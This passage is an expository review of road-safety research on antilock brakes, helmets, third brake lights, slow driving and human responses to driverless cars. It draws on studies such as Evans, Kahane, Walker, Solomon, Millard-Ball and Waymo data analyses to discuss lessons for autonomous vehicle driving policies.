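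The cars with antilock brakes were also a year newer, and newer cars are more prone to being hit from behind. Evans cites a finding that a seven-year-old car in a crash was about 30% less likely than a new one to have been hit in the rear. This may be because worn tyres and brakes make old cars stop less sharply. The bottom two rows of the table show the effect of one model year. Dividing their ratios gives about 0.9, and dividing 0.42 by 0.9 gives 0.47 as the effect of the brakes. The correction is probably slightly too large, because antilock brakes were spreading quickly at the time and more of the 1992 cars in general would have had them.

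Across the five states, the corrected ratio fell by 48% (standard error 6). The equipped cars may have hit the car ahead about half as often, other cars may have run into them almost twice as often, or some of each. To separate the two effects, Evans and Gerrish needed a measure of how much each group of cars was on the road. They used the number of times other vehicles hit each group in the side, assuming that a car's own brakes do not affect this number.

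By that measure, cars with antilock brakes hit the car ahead 32% less often on wet roads (standard error 8), and other cars hit them from behind 30% more often (standard error 14). Dividing 0.68 by 1.30 gives 0.52, which matches the overall ratio. On dry roads, the ratio of the two crash types did not change.

The fall in striking the car ahead is better established than the rise in being struck from behind. The 95% range for the rise runs from about 6% to 60%, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Missouri, where the increase was 74%, and Texas, where it was 30%. The other three states had too few crashes to show anything. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that antilock brakes don't affect side impacts, though they could prevent some cars from sliding into junctions, where they may get hit in the side. If antilock brakes reduced side impacts by 10%, the true rise in rear strikes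 would be 17% instead of 30%, and the fall in striking the car ahead would be 39% instead of 32%. If they reduced side impacts by 23%, there would be no rise in rear strikes. Evans calls the assumption an approximation that is good enough to identify large effects.

### Slower followers or later braking

According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, the rear-end crashes most likely happened because a car with better brakes stops sooner than a car behind it without them. In 1992 and 1993, most of the cars behind did not have these brakes.

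Suppose, for example, that two cars are travelling at 80 km/h (22 metres per second) on a wet road. An emergency stop takes 50 metres with ordinary brakes and 43 metres with antilock brakes, which is the 14% difference from the test track. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the driver behind avoids a crash if

gap > reaction time + (follower's stopping distance − leader's stopping distance) / speed,

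with the gap measured in seconds. When both cars have the same brakes, the last term is zero and the gap only has to exceed the follower's reaction time. Behind a car with antilock brakes, a driver with ordinary brakes needs another 7/22, or about 0.3 seconds. If the two cars change places, the follower has 0.3 seconds to spare. One difference in stopping distance could therefore produce both of the wet-road results.

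It would also explain why nothing changed on dry roads. If antilock brakes shorten a 35-metre dry stop by 5%, the difference is less than a tenth of a second.

The other explanation is risk compensation. Drivers who trust their brakes may follow more closely, brake later and then have to brake harder, which gives the driver behind less warning. The volunteers on the test track braked this way, and the Norwegian taxi drivers shortened their headway by 0.6 seconds, twice the time the brakes save in the example. Higher speed alone would not explain the strikes from behind, because a faster car is harder to catch.

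The evidence favours the difference in stopping distance as the explanation. In its month-by-month comparison, NHTSA found no change in following distance or in how hard people braked. Drivers who had got used to braking late would probably do so on dry roads too, where there was no shift towards being hit from behind. Still, drivers may rely on antilock brakes mainly in the rain, when they help most. Nobody in these studies recorded how the cars in the rear-end crashes had been driven.

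If the stopping-distance explanation is right, the extra crashes happen because the driver in front stops in a shorter distance, while the driver behind keeps a gap that was long enough behind the old kind of car. Neither risk compensation nor response by others is involved. A copied driving policy could cause the same problem. If it detects a hazard half a second before a human driver would and brakes at once, the human behind gets half a second less warning. This may be one reason people run into driverless cars from behind. Recordings of the original drivers would not reveal the problem, because those drivers reacted about as slowly as the people following them.

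### As the brakes spread

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that strikes and one that is struck. While few cars have antilock brakes, those cars can strike others less often and be struck more often, because the other car in most of their crashes doesn't have them. Once every car has them, the number of cars that strike must equal the number that are struck, so a 32% fall in striking and a 30% rise in being struck cannot both continue.

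If later braking causes the rise, a follower with antilock brakes benefits from them but still gets too little warning from the car ahead. If the two effects are independent, they multiply to 0.88 (0.68 × 1.30), so rear-end crashes on wet roads would end up 12% lower than in a fleet without the brakes. Drivers would still cause some of the remaining crashes by braking late.

If the 30% rise occurs because following cars take longer to stop, it would shrink as those cars get antilock brakes. It would fall to about 15% when half of them have the brakes and to zero when all do. Some of the 32% benefit would also disappear, because the car ahead would stop in a shorter distance too. Drivers would keep the benefit when approaching a car that is already stopped or slowing gently. Rear-end crashes on wet roads would therefore fall by between zero and 32%.

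A fall of 12% lies within that range, so the total number of crashes in a fully equipped fleet could not settle the question. Data on which followers run into cars with antilock brakes would be more informative. If slower stopping is the cause, only followers with ordinary brakes should hit these cars more often. If late braking is the cause, followers with antilock brakes should too.

Kahane and Dang studied crashes from 1995 to 2007, the period in which antilock brakes became common. At least 55% of new American cars had them each year from 1994 onwards. The study compares versions of 60 car models with and without the brakes. It adjusts the estimates for fatal crashes to account for airbags, which many models received at about the same time. The table gives the estimated change in crashes for cars with the brakes.

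| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% (not significant) | −6% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% (not significant) | −17% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% | −37% |
| Leaving the road | +9% | +1% (not significant) |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% (not significant) |

Cars with antilock brakes thus had fewer crashes but about as many fatal ones. The 90% range runs from a 4% to an 8% reduction for all crashes, and from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase for fatal crashes. Light trucks and vans had similar results, with 8% fewer crashes and no clear change in fatal ones.

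Fatal crashes in which the car left the road are the main reason deaths did not fall. They rose by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. Risk compensation could be responsible, since a driver who enters a bend too fast may leave the road without hitting anyone else. Evans, who found 39% more rollovers relative to other crashes (standard error 16), thought slightly higher speeds might contribute. Another possible explanation is that antilock brakes let a panicking driver steer while braking hard, so the car may swerve off the road to avoid an obstacle that it would have hit with locked wheels.

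The increase was much larger in the early years, at 28%. In 1995 NHTSA and the industry began teaching drivers to keep their foot on the pedal and not to expect shorter stops everywhere. The increase later shrank, which suggests that much of the early increase came from people using unfamiliar brakes badly. If drivers had been taking more risks because they trusted the brakes, one might expect the problem to have grown as they got used to them. An analysis by Harless and Hoffer also supports the misuse explanation. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with the brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer, and the excess among drinking drivers was gone by 1996 to 1998. In the longer record, however, Kahane and Dang found that the remaining increase was not limited to drinking drivers, and they had no convincing explanation for it.

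Kahane and Dang's study can't show why other cars ran into cars with antilock brakes from behind. They estimate the effect of the brakes by comparing crashes that the brakes might influence with a control group of crashes that they assume the brakes don't influence. The control group includes cars hit from behind. If the brakes cause more of these crashes, the control group grows, and every other type of crash seems to have become rarer by comparison.

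The resulting error is probably moderate. In the sample of all crashes, about 11% of the control group's crashes happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. If the brakes increased these crashes by 30%, the control group would grow by about 3%, and the overall reduction in crashes would be about 3% instead of 6%. The estimated reduction in fatal crashes is only 1%, so a bias of this size could hide a small increase.

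One result suggests that most of the benefit of antilock brakes does not depend on other people having worse brakes. Cars with antilock brakes had 37% fewer at-fault collisions on slippery roads at a time when many of the cars around them had the same brakes. If the benefit had come mainly from stopping faster than the car ahead, it should have been well below the 32% that Evans and Gerrish found when the brakes were rare. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they cover different types of collision.

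A company could make a similar mistake with driverless cars if it judged their safety by comparing the crashes they caused with the crashes in which other drivers ran into them. A new version that braked more abruptly might cause other drivers to rear-end it more often. The share of crashes it caused would then fall, and it would look safer than the old version.

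## Helmets, brake lights and slow driving: how others react to caution

Unlike antilock brakes, some precautions are visible to other road users, who can react to them. A motorist sees a cyclist's helmet before deciding how much room to leave, and an extra brake light works only if the driver behind responds to it. Slow driving leaves the drivers behind little choice but to slow down or overtake.

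### Overtaking a cyclist in a helmet

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007), a psychologist measured how closely motorists passed him as he cycled 320 km in the English cities of Salisbury and Bristol. He hid an ultrasonic distance sensor on his bicycle, and every few kilometres he put on or took off a helmet, or changed his distance from the edge of the road. Across 2,355 recorded overtakes, vehicles passed 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet.

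Walker was more interested in close passes than in the average distance, so he compared the closest quarter of overtakes with the most distant quarter. With the helmet on, the odds of a pass being in the closest quarter rather than the most distant were 1.4 times as high (95% range 1.1 to 1.8).

Walker offers two explanations for why drivers pass closer to cyclists with helmets. Drivers may think a collision would do less harm to a cyclist with a helmet, although Walker doubts that many would consider any collision acceptable. Or they may think a cyclist with a helmet is less likely to swerve. In an earlier survey that Walker cites, drivers often described helmeted cyclists as more serious, sensible and predictable. If the second explanation is right, drivers are responding to apparent caution rather than to protection, which makes the result more relevant to a policy copied from cautious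 agents. People who expect a cyclist to ride predictably may leave less room for unexpected moves, such as avoiding a pothole, which even experienced cyclists sometimes have to do.

Walker also recorded 281 overtakes on a single road, with and without a long wig that made him look like a woman from behind. Drivers left about 14 cm more room when he wore the wig. The wig gave him no protection, so motorists do adjust to a cyclist's appearance. They may have thought women were less predictable, but they may also have thought women were more fragile, wanted to be polite, or rarely seen a woman cycling.

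Drivers also responded to Walker's position, but for each metre he moved out from the edge, they moved out by only 73 cm, so he lost 27 cm of clearance. Many experienced cyclists ride well out because they believe drivers then give them more space, as Walker himself had. Riding further out can still be sensible, since it keeps the cyclist away from drains and car doors and leaves somewhere to go if a vehicle comes too close. But a cyclist who expected drivers to move out by the same distance would overestimate the benefit.

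### What survives of the helmet effect

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data and found that part of the 8.5 cm difference came from where he had ridden. At 25 cm from the edge, where vehicles left the most room, they overtook him 426 times without the helmet and only 244 times with it. After adjusting for his position, the size of the vehicle and the city, Olivier and Walter estimated the difference at 5.8 cm (standard error 1.5), which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

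They argued that the helmet's effect on passing distance doesn't matter for safety, because helmet wearing hardly changes how often vehicles pass within one metre, a common recommended minimum. Vehicles came that close in 5.2% of overtakes with the helmet and 4.1% without it. After adjustment, the odds of such a pass were 1.13 times as high with the helmet, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.68. Most of the passes in Walker's closest quarter were more than a metre away.

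Robinson and Walker (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards most of the information about how drivers behaved. They also argued that the reanalysis had too little statistical power and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse its conclusion. By their measure, drivers passed closer when the rider wore a helmet, with the whole distribution of passes shifting by just over a fifth of a standard deviation.

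Olivier and Walter's figures support the complaint about statistical power. They calculate that a study would need about 14,000 overtakes, six times as many as Walker recorded, for an 80% chance of detecting a small increase in passes under a metre. Their result also depends on the distance used to define a close pass. The adjusted odds of a pass under 1.5 metres are 1.21 times as high with the helmet (1.02 to 1.44), and the odds of one under two metres are 1.46 times as high.

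They also objected that Walker's sample was so large that a trivial difference became statistically significant. When they drew samples of 330 overtakes or fewer from his data, the adjusted helmet effect was no longer significant. But small samples miss small effects even when they are real, so this result gives no reason to think the difference is spurious, though it does give a reason to ask whether six centimetres matter.

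If every vehicle passed 5.8 cm closer and passing distances roughly followed a bell curve, the share of passes within a metre would rise from 4.1% to about 5.6%, an increase of about a third. The observed share, 5.2%, is not far from that. The data are therefore compatible with either a meaningful rise in close passes or no rise.

The remaining evidence is that vehicles passed one man in two English cities slightly closer, on average, when he wore a helmet. Walker knew when he was wearing it, so he may have unintentionally ridden slightly differently. Vehicles hit him twice, both times with the helmet on, but there would be about a one in four chance of that even if the helmet made no difference. The result also doesn't show whether helmets make cyclists less safe overall, because a helmet that brings cars six centimetres closer may still prevent more injuries than it causes.

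How drivers respond to a cyclist's helmet may depend on how many cyclists wear one. In 1999, about 22% of cyclists on major British roads wore helmets. Olivier and Walter contrast this with Melbourne, where helmets are compulsory and observers at red lights saw only eight of 4,225 cyclists without one. A motorist there can hardly use helmets to identify predictable riders, just as seat belts no longer identified careful drivers once the law required everyone to wear them.

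### The third brake light

American regulations have required a third brake light on new cars since September 1985. It sits on the car's centre line, usually higher than the other two, and comes on only when the driver brakes. In tests it let the driver behind react about 0.11 seconds sooner. A car at 80 km/h travels 2.4 metres in that time.

The regulators expected a large benefit because trials in the late 1970s had found one. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) compared 5,400 telephone-company vehicles, half of them with the extra light, over 55 million miles. Those with the light had 53% fewer rear impacts in which the struck car had been braking. An earlier trial with taxis had found a 54% fall. The light can't help when the car in front isn't braking, as in about a third of rear impacts, so these results amount to about 35%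 fewer rear impacts overall.

The benefit looked much smaller once the light was standard. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (1998), Kahane and Hertz say NHTSA's earlier evaluations found a fall of 15% in the summer of 1986 and 11.3% in 1987. They then applied one method to police records from eight states for each year from 1986 to 1995.

| Period | Earlier estimates | One method for all years |
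|---|---|---|
| Fleet trials, 1976–79 | 34–36% | not covered |
| 1986 | 15% | 5.1% |
| 1987 | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| 1988 | none | 7.2% |
| 1989–95 | none | 4.3% |

The figures are reductions in all rear impacts. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, used insurance claims instead of police records and found a 5% reduction for 1986 to 1991. That supports the lower numbers in the right-hand column.

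Much of the difference between the columns comes from how the studies treated the age of cars. In Florida in 1987, cars from the 1985 model year, mostly without the light, had 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. The 1986 models had 25,989 other crashes, so without any effect of the light they should have had about 7,667 rear impacts. They had 7,161, or 7% fewer. But comparing the 1986 models with 1980 models would make the light appear to increase rear impacts by 20%, because newer cars tend to be hit from behind more often, which Evans also had to correct for.

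This age effect is weak for the first three years and then grows, but NHTSA had assumed in its evaluation for 1987 that it builds up evenly from year to year. NHTSA therefore overcorrected for age and overstated the benefit of the light. Kahane and Hertz conclude that a better correction would have brought NHTSA's 11.3% close to their 8.5%. The 15% for 1986 came from a much smaller sample, with an uncertainty range that extended down to 7% or lower.

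### Novelty and changes of method

The right-hand column is the best evidence that the effect faded, because its figures were all calculated using the same method. The benefit in 1989–1995 was half what it had been in 1987, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahane and Hertz suggest that drivers got used to the light and began to ignore it.

The 1986 figure doesn't fit this account. The light was newest that year and should have worked best, yet the estimate is lower than for 1987. With the wider margins of error that Kahane and Hertz prefer, the difference could be due to chance. Drivers may also have seen many of these lights already, since manufacturers had produced or imported about four million kits for older cars by mid-1986.

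It is harder to tell how much of the larger drop, from about 35% in the trials to 8.5% in 1987, came from fading novelty and how much from differences in method. Drivers in the trials reported their own crashes, while the later figures include only crashes that the police recorded. If the light mainly prevented minor bumps, police records would miss much of its benefit. Kahane and Hertz doubt that this explains much, because the 1987 evaluation had found fairly similar benefits across many types and severities of crash. But the trials also used taxis and company cars, which differ from private cars in where and how much people drive them. A 12-month trial also could not show whether the effect would last. Novelty may well explain a large part of this drop, but the later figures, which were measured consistently, show a loss of only about four percentage points.

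The light's benefit faded most in crashes involving three or more vehicles. In 1987 the light reduced a car's risk of being hit from behind in such a crash by 14.6%, compared with 9.8% in two-vehicle crashes. For 1989 to 1995 the reductions were 2.5% and 5.5%, respectively. Perhaps drivers no longer noticed a light two cars ahead. Kahane and Hertz also mention that tall vans and dark windows were becoming more common and could block the view. In that case, the light lost some of its benefit because the vehicles around it changed, even if drivers paid as much attention as before.

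Some of the benefit seems to last. By 1995 most cars on the road had the light, but its effect had barely changed since 1989. Light trucks got it between 1991 and 1994, when drivers already knew it from cars, and early data show about 5% fewer rear impacts for them (0.3% to 9.4%), so a clearer signal can evidently help people who are used to it. The light helps most where drivers have little else to look at. In five states, it reduced rear impacts by 6.1% away from traffic signals and signs and by 1.8% near them.

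These estimates compare cars with and without the light in the same year, when the same drivers were following both. If drivers got used to clearer signals and began to watch the road less, they would hit both kinds of car more often, and the comparison would not show the increase. Kahane and Hertz predict that the light will prevent at least 92,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck has it. This assumes that giving every vehicle the light would lower the crash rate by the full difference between cars with it and cars without it.

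A small trial of a copied driving policy could mislead a company in the same way. If a few of its cars brake earlier and more visibly than people expect, the drivers behind may watch them unusually closely. Drivers could watch less closely once thousands of such cars are on the road, even if the cars behave exactly as they did in the trial.

### Slow drivers on fast roads

People often cite slow driving as a case where caution is dangerous. The usual evidence comes from *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), in which David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads examined 600 miles of main rural highway in 11 states. He took the estimated speeds of about 10,000 drivers from accident reports and compared them with the speeds his colleagues had measured for 290,000 drivers on the same roads. The average speed was 52 miles per hour (84 km/h). The table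 gives some of his daytime results.

| Speed (mph) | Share of all driving | Drivers in crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 22 or less | 0.1% | 43,238 |
| 23–32 | 1.0% | 1,147 |
| 38–42 | 9.0% | 223 |
| 43–47 | 14.2% | 177 |
| 48–52 | 25.7% | 127 |
| 63–72 | 11.1% | 84 |
| 73 or more | 1.4% | 139 |

Solomon concluded that drivers are more likely to crash the further their speed is from the average, in either direction. On individual roads, the crash rate was usually lowest at or a little above that road's average speed. Data on rear-end collisions seemed to support his conclusion. In a third of those between two cars, the cars' speeds had differed by at least 30 mph, compared with only 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

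There is a plausible mechanism. Suppose that q cars an hour travel in one direction, all at speed V, and one more car travels at speed v. The number of overtakes that involve this car in each mile is

q × |1/v − 1/V|.

If a road carries 200 cars an hour at 50 mph, a car at 40 mph is overtaken once per mile. A car at 60 mph overtakes two cars every three miles, and a car at 50 mph is involved in no overtaking. If overtaking is dangerous, both the slow and the fast driver add danger by driving at a different speed from everyone else.

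The economist Charles Lave made this argument in *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 MPH Limit* (1985). Lave compared American states and found that death rates were related to how much drivers' speeds varied, but not clearly to the average speed. On this view, a speed limit should mainly help drivers travel at similar speeds.

However, data on whole states can't show that slow drivers cause the danger. Lave measured the spread of speeds as the gap between the average speed and the speed that only the fastest 15% of drivers exceed, so his measure reflects fast drivers more than slow ones. A wide spread could also raise deaths without any interaction between cars. Suppose each driver's risk of death grows with the fourth power of that driver's own speed. If half of all drivers travel at 50 mph and half at 70, there will be 17% more deaths than if all travel at 60, even though the average speed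 is the same and the slow half is much safer than the fast half.

### Turning cars and mistaken speeds

Critics of Solomon's curve have concentrated on its steep left-hand side. A car slowing to turn off the highway may be hit by the car behind or by one it turns in front of. The accident report may then give its speed as 15 mph, although it was travelling as fast as everyone else a few seconds before. Solomon's data fit this concern, since angle collisions made up more than a third of crash involvements below 25 mph and usually less than 15% at higher speeds.

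Solomon acknowledged that up to half of the crash involvements between 10 and 30 mph could have happened at intersections, but argued that removing them would lower the curve only a little. Even halved, the rate for drivers at 22 mph or less would be about 100 times the average for all speeds. But cars also slow down for driveways and queues, and Solomon's estimate of how much people drive at low speed is questionable. His colleagues measured speeds at sites chosen to represent each road's average, away from reduced-speed zones, while the accident reports covered the whole road. If people did 1% of their driving at 22 mph or less, instead of 0.1%, the crash rate at those speeds would be a tenth of the figure in the table.

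Wrong speeds in the accident reports would have a similar effect. Police officers or the drivers themselves estimated the speeds, and 21% of the reports had no estimate, so Solomon filled the gaps using other information about the driver and vehicle. He found that the main pattern would remain even if every driver had understated their speed by five or ten miles per hour. Occasional large errors are more of a problem, because so little driving took place at low speeds. If reports wrongly put 5% of the drivers in daytime crashes at 22 mph or less, the crash rate at those speeds would appear to be about 50 times the average, even if driving slowly were perfectly safe.

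Solomon's figures for different kinds of road are also weak evidence against the theory that overtaking causes the danger. Drivers have to use the oncoming lane to pass a slow car on a two-lane road, but not on a divided four-lane road. Yet according to Solomon's tables, the daytime crash rate at 22 mph or less was nearly four times as high on the four-lane roads (a sentence in his text reverses the comparison). The evidence is weak because the four-lane roads carried more traffic, so a slow car there would have had more cars coming up behind it.

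*Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), a later study from Adelaide, avoided the main weaknesses of Solomon's method. Kloeden and colleagues investigated crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit. They worked out each car's speed from physical evidence at the scene and left out cars that had been slowing or turning. They then compared these speeds with those of cars that passed the same places at similar times without crashing. The risk of being in an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. Below 60, they found no sign of the steep increase in risk shown in Solomon's curve, and the group's later study of rural roads also found no extra risk for slower-than-average drivers.

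The Adelaide results are better evidence about drivers somewhat slower than the traffic than about someone who crawls along a highway at 20 mph, because the data include few drivers that slow and leave out crashes without injuries. A very slow vehicle could still be dangerous on a fast road, particularly at night or just beyond a bend. There is less evidence of danger for a driver who deliberately keeps to 45 mph among others at 50. Even in Solomon's table, the crash rate for 43–47 mph is only about 40% higher than for 48–52 mph, and some of that difference could come from junctions, driveways and errors in the speeds.

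The slow driver is therefore a poor example of unsafe caution. The wet-road crashes behind cars with antilock brakes are a better example because the comparison between cars is more careful and the reason for the extra crashes is easier to identify.

Both Solomon and the Adelaide researchers could have missed crashes that a slow driver provokes but isn't physically involved in. Suppose an impatient driver pulls out to pass a slow car and hits an oncoming one. Solomon would count only the two drivers who collided, and the Adelaide method would also leave out the slow driver. If the impatient driver had been speeding up to overtake, the crash would even make high speeds look more dangerous and low speeds safer. To find out whether a cautious driving policy provokes such crashes, a company would have to record what happens around its cars, including collisions between other vehicles.

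## How people behave around driverless cars they expect to yield

Companies commonly program driverless cars to stop for anyone in their way. People who know this have less reason to wait for these cars when walking, or to leave them room when driving. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to work out how pedestrians would respond. Other researchers have looked for such responses in simulators, on test sites and in recordings of real traffic.

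### The crosswalk game

The game is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the players are a pedestrian at the kerb, who can cross or wait, and the driver of an approaching car, who can yield or keep going. The table gives invented payoffs, in seconds that each player loses. Being hit counts as a loss of ten million seconds, or nearly four months, for the pedestrian.

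| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | pedestrian 0, driver 5 | pedestrian 10,000,000, driver 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian 10, driver 5 | pedestrian 10, driver 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither the pedestrian nor the driver would gain by changing only their own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. Which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do, and therefore on local habits. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them even more reason to wait.

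On most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of the argument, Millard-Ball attributes this to the chance that a driver is drunk or not paying attention. Suppose a driver fails to stop with probability q. Stepping out is then worthwhile if

q × 10,000,000 < 10,

which means that q has to be below one in a million. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, stepping out costs the pedestrian 1,000 seconds on average, so it is better to wait. If a driverless car fails once in ten million times, stepping out costs one second and the pedestrian should cross. The outcome in which the pedestrian waits is no longer stable, because the car will not keep going. Its policy is exploitable, meaning that another actor can gain by departing from its usual behaviour.

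This prediction requires either that pedestrians can recognise the car as driverless or, as Millard-Ball concedes according to TransportXtra, that few human drivers are left. With the numbers above, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should step out only if more than 99% of them are driverless.

Pedestrians must also be certain that the car is cautious before they step out. Someone who believes that the car fails once in 100,000 times will count the risk of stepping out as a loss of 100 seconds and will wait, however safe the car really is. The car also needs room to stop. At 50 km/h it needs about 14 metres even when braking hard, so no policy can protect a person who steps out ten metres ahead.

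The last assumption is that pedestrians lose nothing by blocking the car. A 1% chance of a fine worth an hour of the pedestrian's time would be equivalent to losing 36 seconds by stepping out, which is enough to make waiting the better choice. Millard-Ball describes three possible futures. Cities could use fences and enforcement to deter pedestrians from stepping out, pedestrians could take over city streets and slow cars down, or travellers could go back to driving themselves because driverless cars have become too slow.

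The main harm in these scenarios is delay. People who exploit a driverless car's caution don't get hurt if it can stop every time, but they are in danger if they misjudge its braking distance or mistake a human-driven car for a driverless one. Millard-Ball also suggests that driverless cars could worsen congestion by cutting in on one another, since each could rely on the other to brake.

### Playing the game with a real vehicle

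Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a small driverless vehicle that did not always yield. Whenever it was on course to collide with the pedestrian, it chose at random between full and half speed. The chance of slowing rose as the two got closer but never reached 100%. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take such small steps that they walked about 3.5 times slower than usual. A passenger in the vehicle could cut the power at any time.

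The pedestrian went first after 57% of the 572 recorded moments of conflict. This share is weak evidence of who would normally win, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian had won and further away after the pedestrian had lost, which pushes the result towards half. Soni and Fox's model fitted the participants' behaviour best when the penalty for a collision was set to only three seconds of lost time. They suggest that people were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as contact, and that a vehicle this slow was not very frightening.

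The passenger made three emergency stops. All the participants involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger's control and would not have been so aggressive without it. They took advantage of a guarantee of safety, as the game predicts, but in only three of 540 crossings.

A vehicle trained on human driving will also sometimes keep going, because people do. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had 50 drivers meet three kinds of car at junctions in virtual reality. One kind always yielded, and another never did. The third used a neural network, trained on how human drivers had behaved towards each other at junctions, to decide whether to yield. Drivers felt less stress and hesitated less with the third kind.

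Yang and colleagues studied how the encounters felt, not whether anyone took advantage of the car. Their result is still relevant to choosing which drivers to copy, because a policy copied from only a company's most cautious drivers will probably be closer to the car that always yields than a policy copied from all of them.

### The GATEway trial

The GATEway project studied driverless vehicles in Greenwich, London. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) tested whether people treat a car differently just because they believe it is driverless. Sixty drivers read that driverless cars avoid risk and obey traffic laws, then each made ten short drives in a simulator.

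In four of the drives, participants had to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). The gaps between the cars grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds. Either 20% or 80% of the cars had the roof sensors of a driverless car, and TRL tested no shares in between. All the cars behaved identically, so any difference in how people treated them had to come from what people expected the cars to do.

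On average, drivers pulled out into a gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars were driverless and 4.42 seconds when 80% were. The gaps grew in half-second steps, so the difference is roughly what we would see if two in five drivers had taken the next smaller gap. If the share of driverless cars made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). TRL also tested many other outcomes, including acceleration and how safe people felt, and most showed no effect, so this one result could easily be due to chance.

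The drivers also did not seek out driverless cars. When 20% of the cars were driverless, 18% of the drivers who pulled out between cars did so in front of a driverless one, and when 80% were driverless, 82% did. They did not accept clearly smaller gaps in front of driverless cars than in front of other cars. People may have become bolder in general when most of the traffic looked driverless, but someone who wanted to exploit a car's caution would presumably have picked a cautious car. TRL notes that the comparison between types of car may have been too weak to detect a small difference, because drivers chose for themselves where to pull out.

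In the other six drives, participants had to overtake a slow car. They could move out in front of a car approaching in the next lane or let it pass first. They moved out in front in 36 of 240 drives (15%) when the approaching car looked driverless, and in 9 of 120 (7.5%) when it looked human-driven. But four people made nearly half of these moves, and only one of them said the type of car had influenced him. Some drivers noticed what kind of car it was only after it had passed. TRL considered the numbers too small for a statistical test.

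TRL called its conclusions tentative, although The Times covered the trial under the headline *Driverless cars make human motorists take more chances*. The trial could also have missed a real effect, because participants described themselves as mostly patient and careful drivers, nobody was in a hurry, and they knew about driverless cars mainly from an information sheet. A few said they would pull out in front of a driverless car if they were short of time.

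Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, found a clearer response among 18 people who drove their own cars on a closed site in the Netherlands. They sometimes encountered an ordinary car and sometimes a mock driverless car that a person secretly controlled. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the mock driverless car. When they could recognise it as driverless, they also merged closer in front of it after overtaking. The sample was small, and participants knew that researchers were watching them.

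### Merging in front of driverless cars in traffic

Driverless cars record the vehicles around them, so researchers can study how people drive near them without recruiting participants. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They found 706 cases of a human driver merging in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 of a human driver merging in front of another human driver nearby.

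| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed of the merging car | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |

The median gap was two metres shorter in front of the Waymo car, although the very shortest gaps were rarer there. The difference in medians is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was still 1.7 metres when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

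The paper offers two explanations for the shorter gaps in front of the Waymo car. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they would not take in front of a person, or the car's smooth braking may have unconsciously led them to feel that a short gap is safe. To support the first explanation, the paper notes that merging drivers were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven one. But a car that merges at a higher speed is pulling away, so its driver needs less room. In more than nine out of ten merges in front of the Waymo car, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. The shorter gaps may therefore be due more to the Waymo car's lower relative speed than to what drivers think of it.

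Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that the Waymo car tends to leave more space in front of it, which could itself make these merges possible. If so, drivers are responding to the car's caution but need not know that it is driverless. They might merge the same way in front of a human driver who left as much space.

The study measures how people merge but not how often, although both affect the risk of a crash. The recordings contain 4.5 times as many merges in front of human drivers as in front of Waymo cars, but they also contain many more human drivers. If an average recording had, say, nine human-driven cars close enough to count, drivers would have merged in front of each Waymo car twice as often as in front of each human-driven one. Waymo has also made its cars drive more assertively since the recordings were made.

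### Following distance

People may also respond by following a driverless car more closely. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to compare 229 cases of a human following a driverless car on a highway with 1,246 cases of a human following another human. At low speeds, people drove closer behind the driverless car. At 20 km/h, the study estimated that they left about 8 metres, compared with 10 metres behind a human driver.

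The difference disappeared above about 42 km/h and reversed above 103 km/h, where people stayed further behind the driverless car than behind a human-driven one. When they passed it in the next lane, they left about 0.8 metres more room to the side, although that estimate comes from only 63 passes. Huang and colleagues, who had no information on what the drivers were thinking, suggest that drivers may be curious about driverless cars and feel in control when they follow one closely at low speed, but trust them less when going fast.

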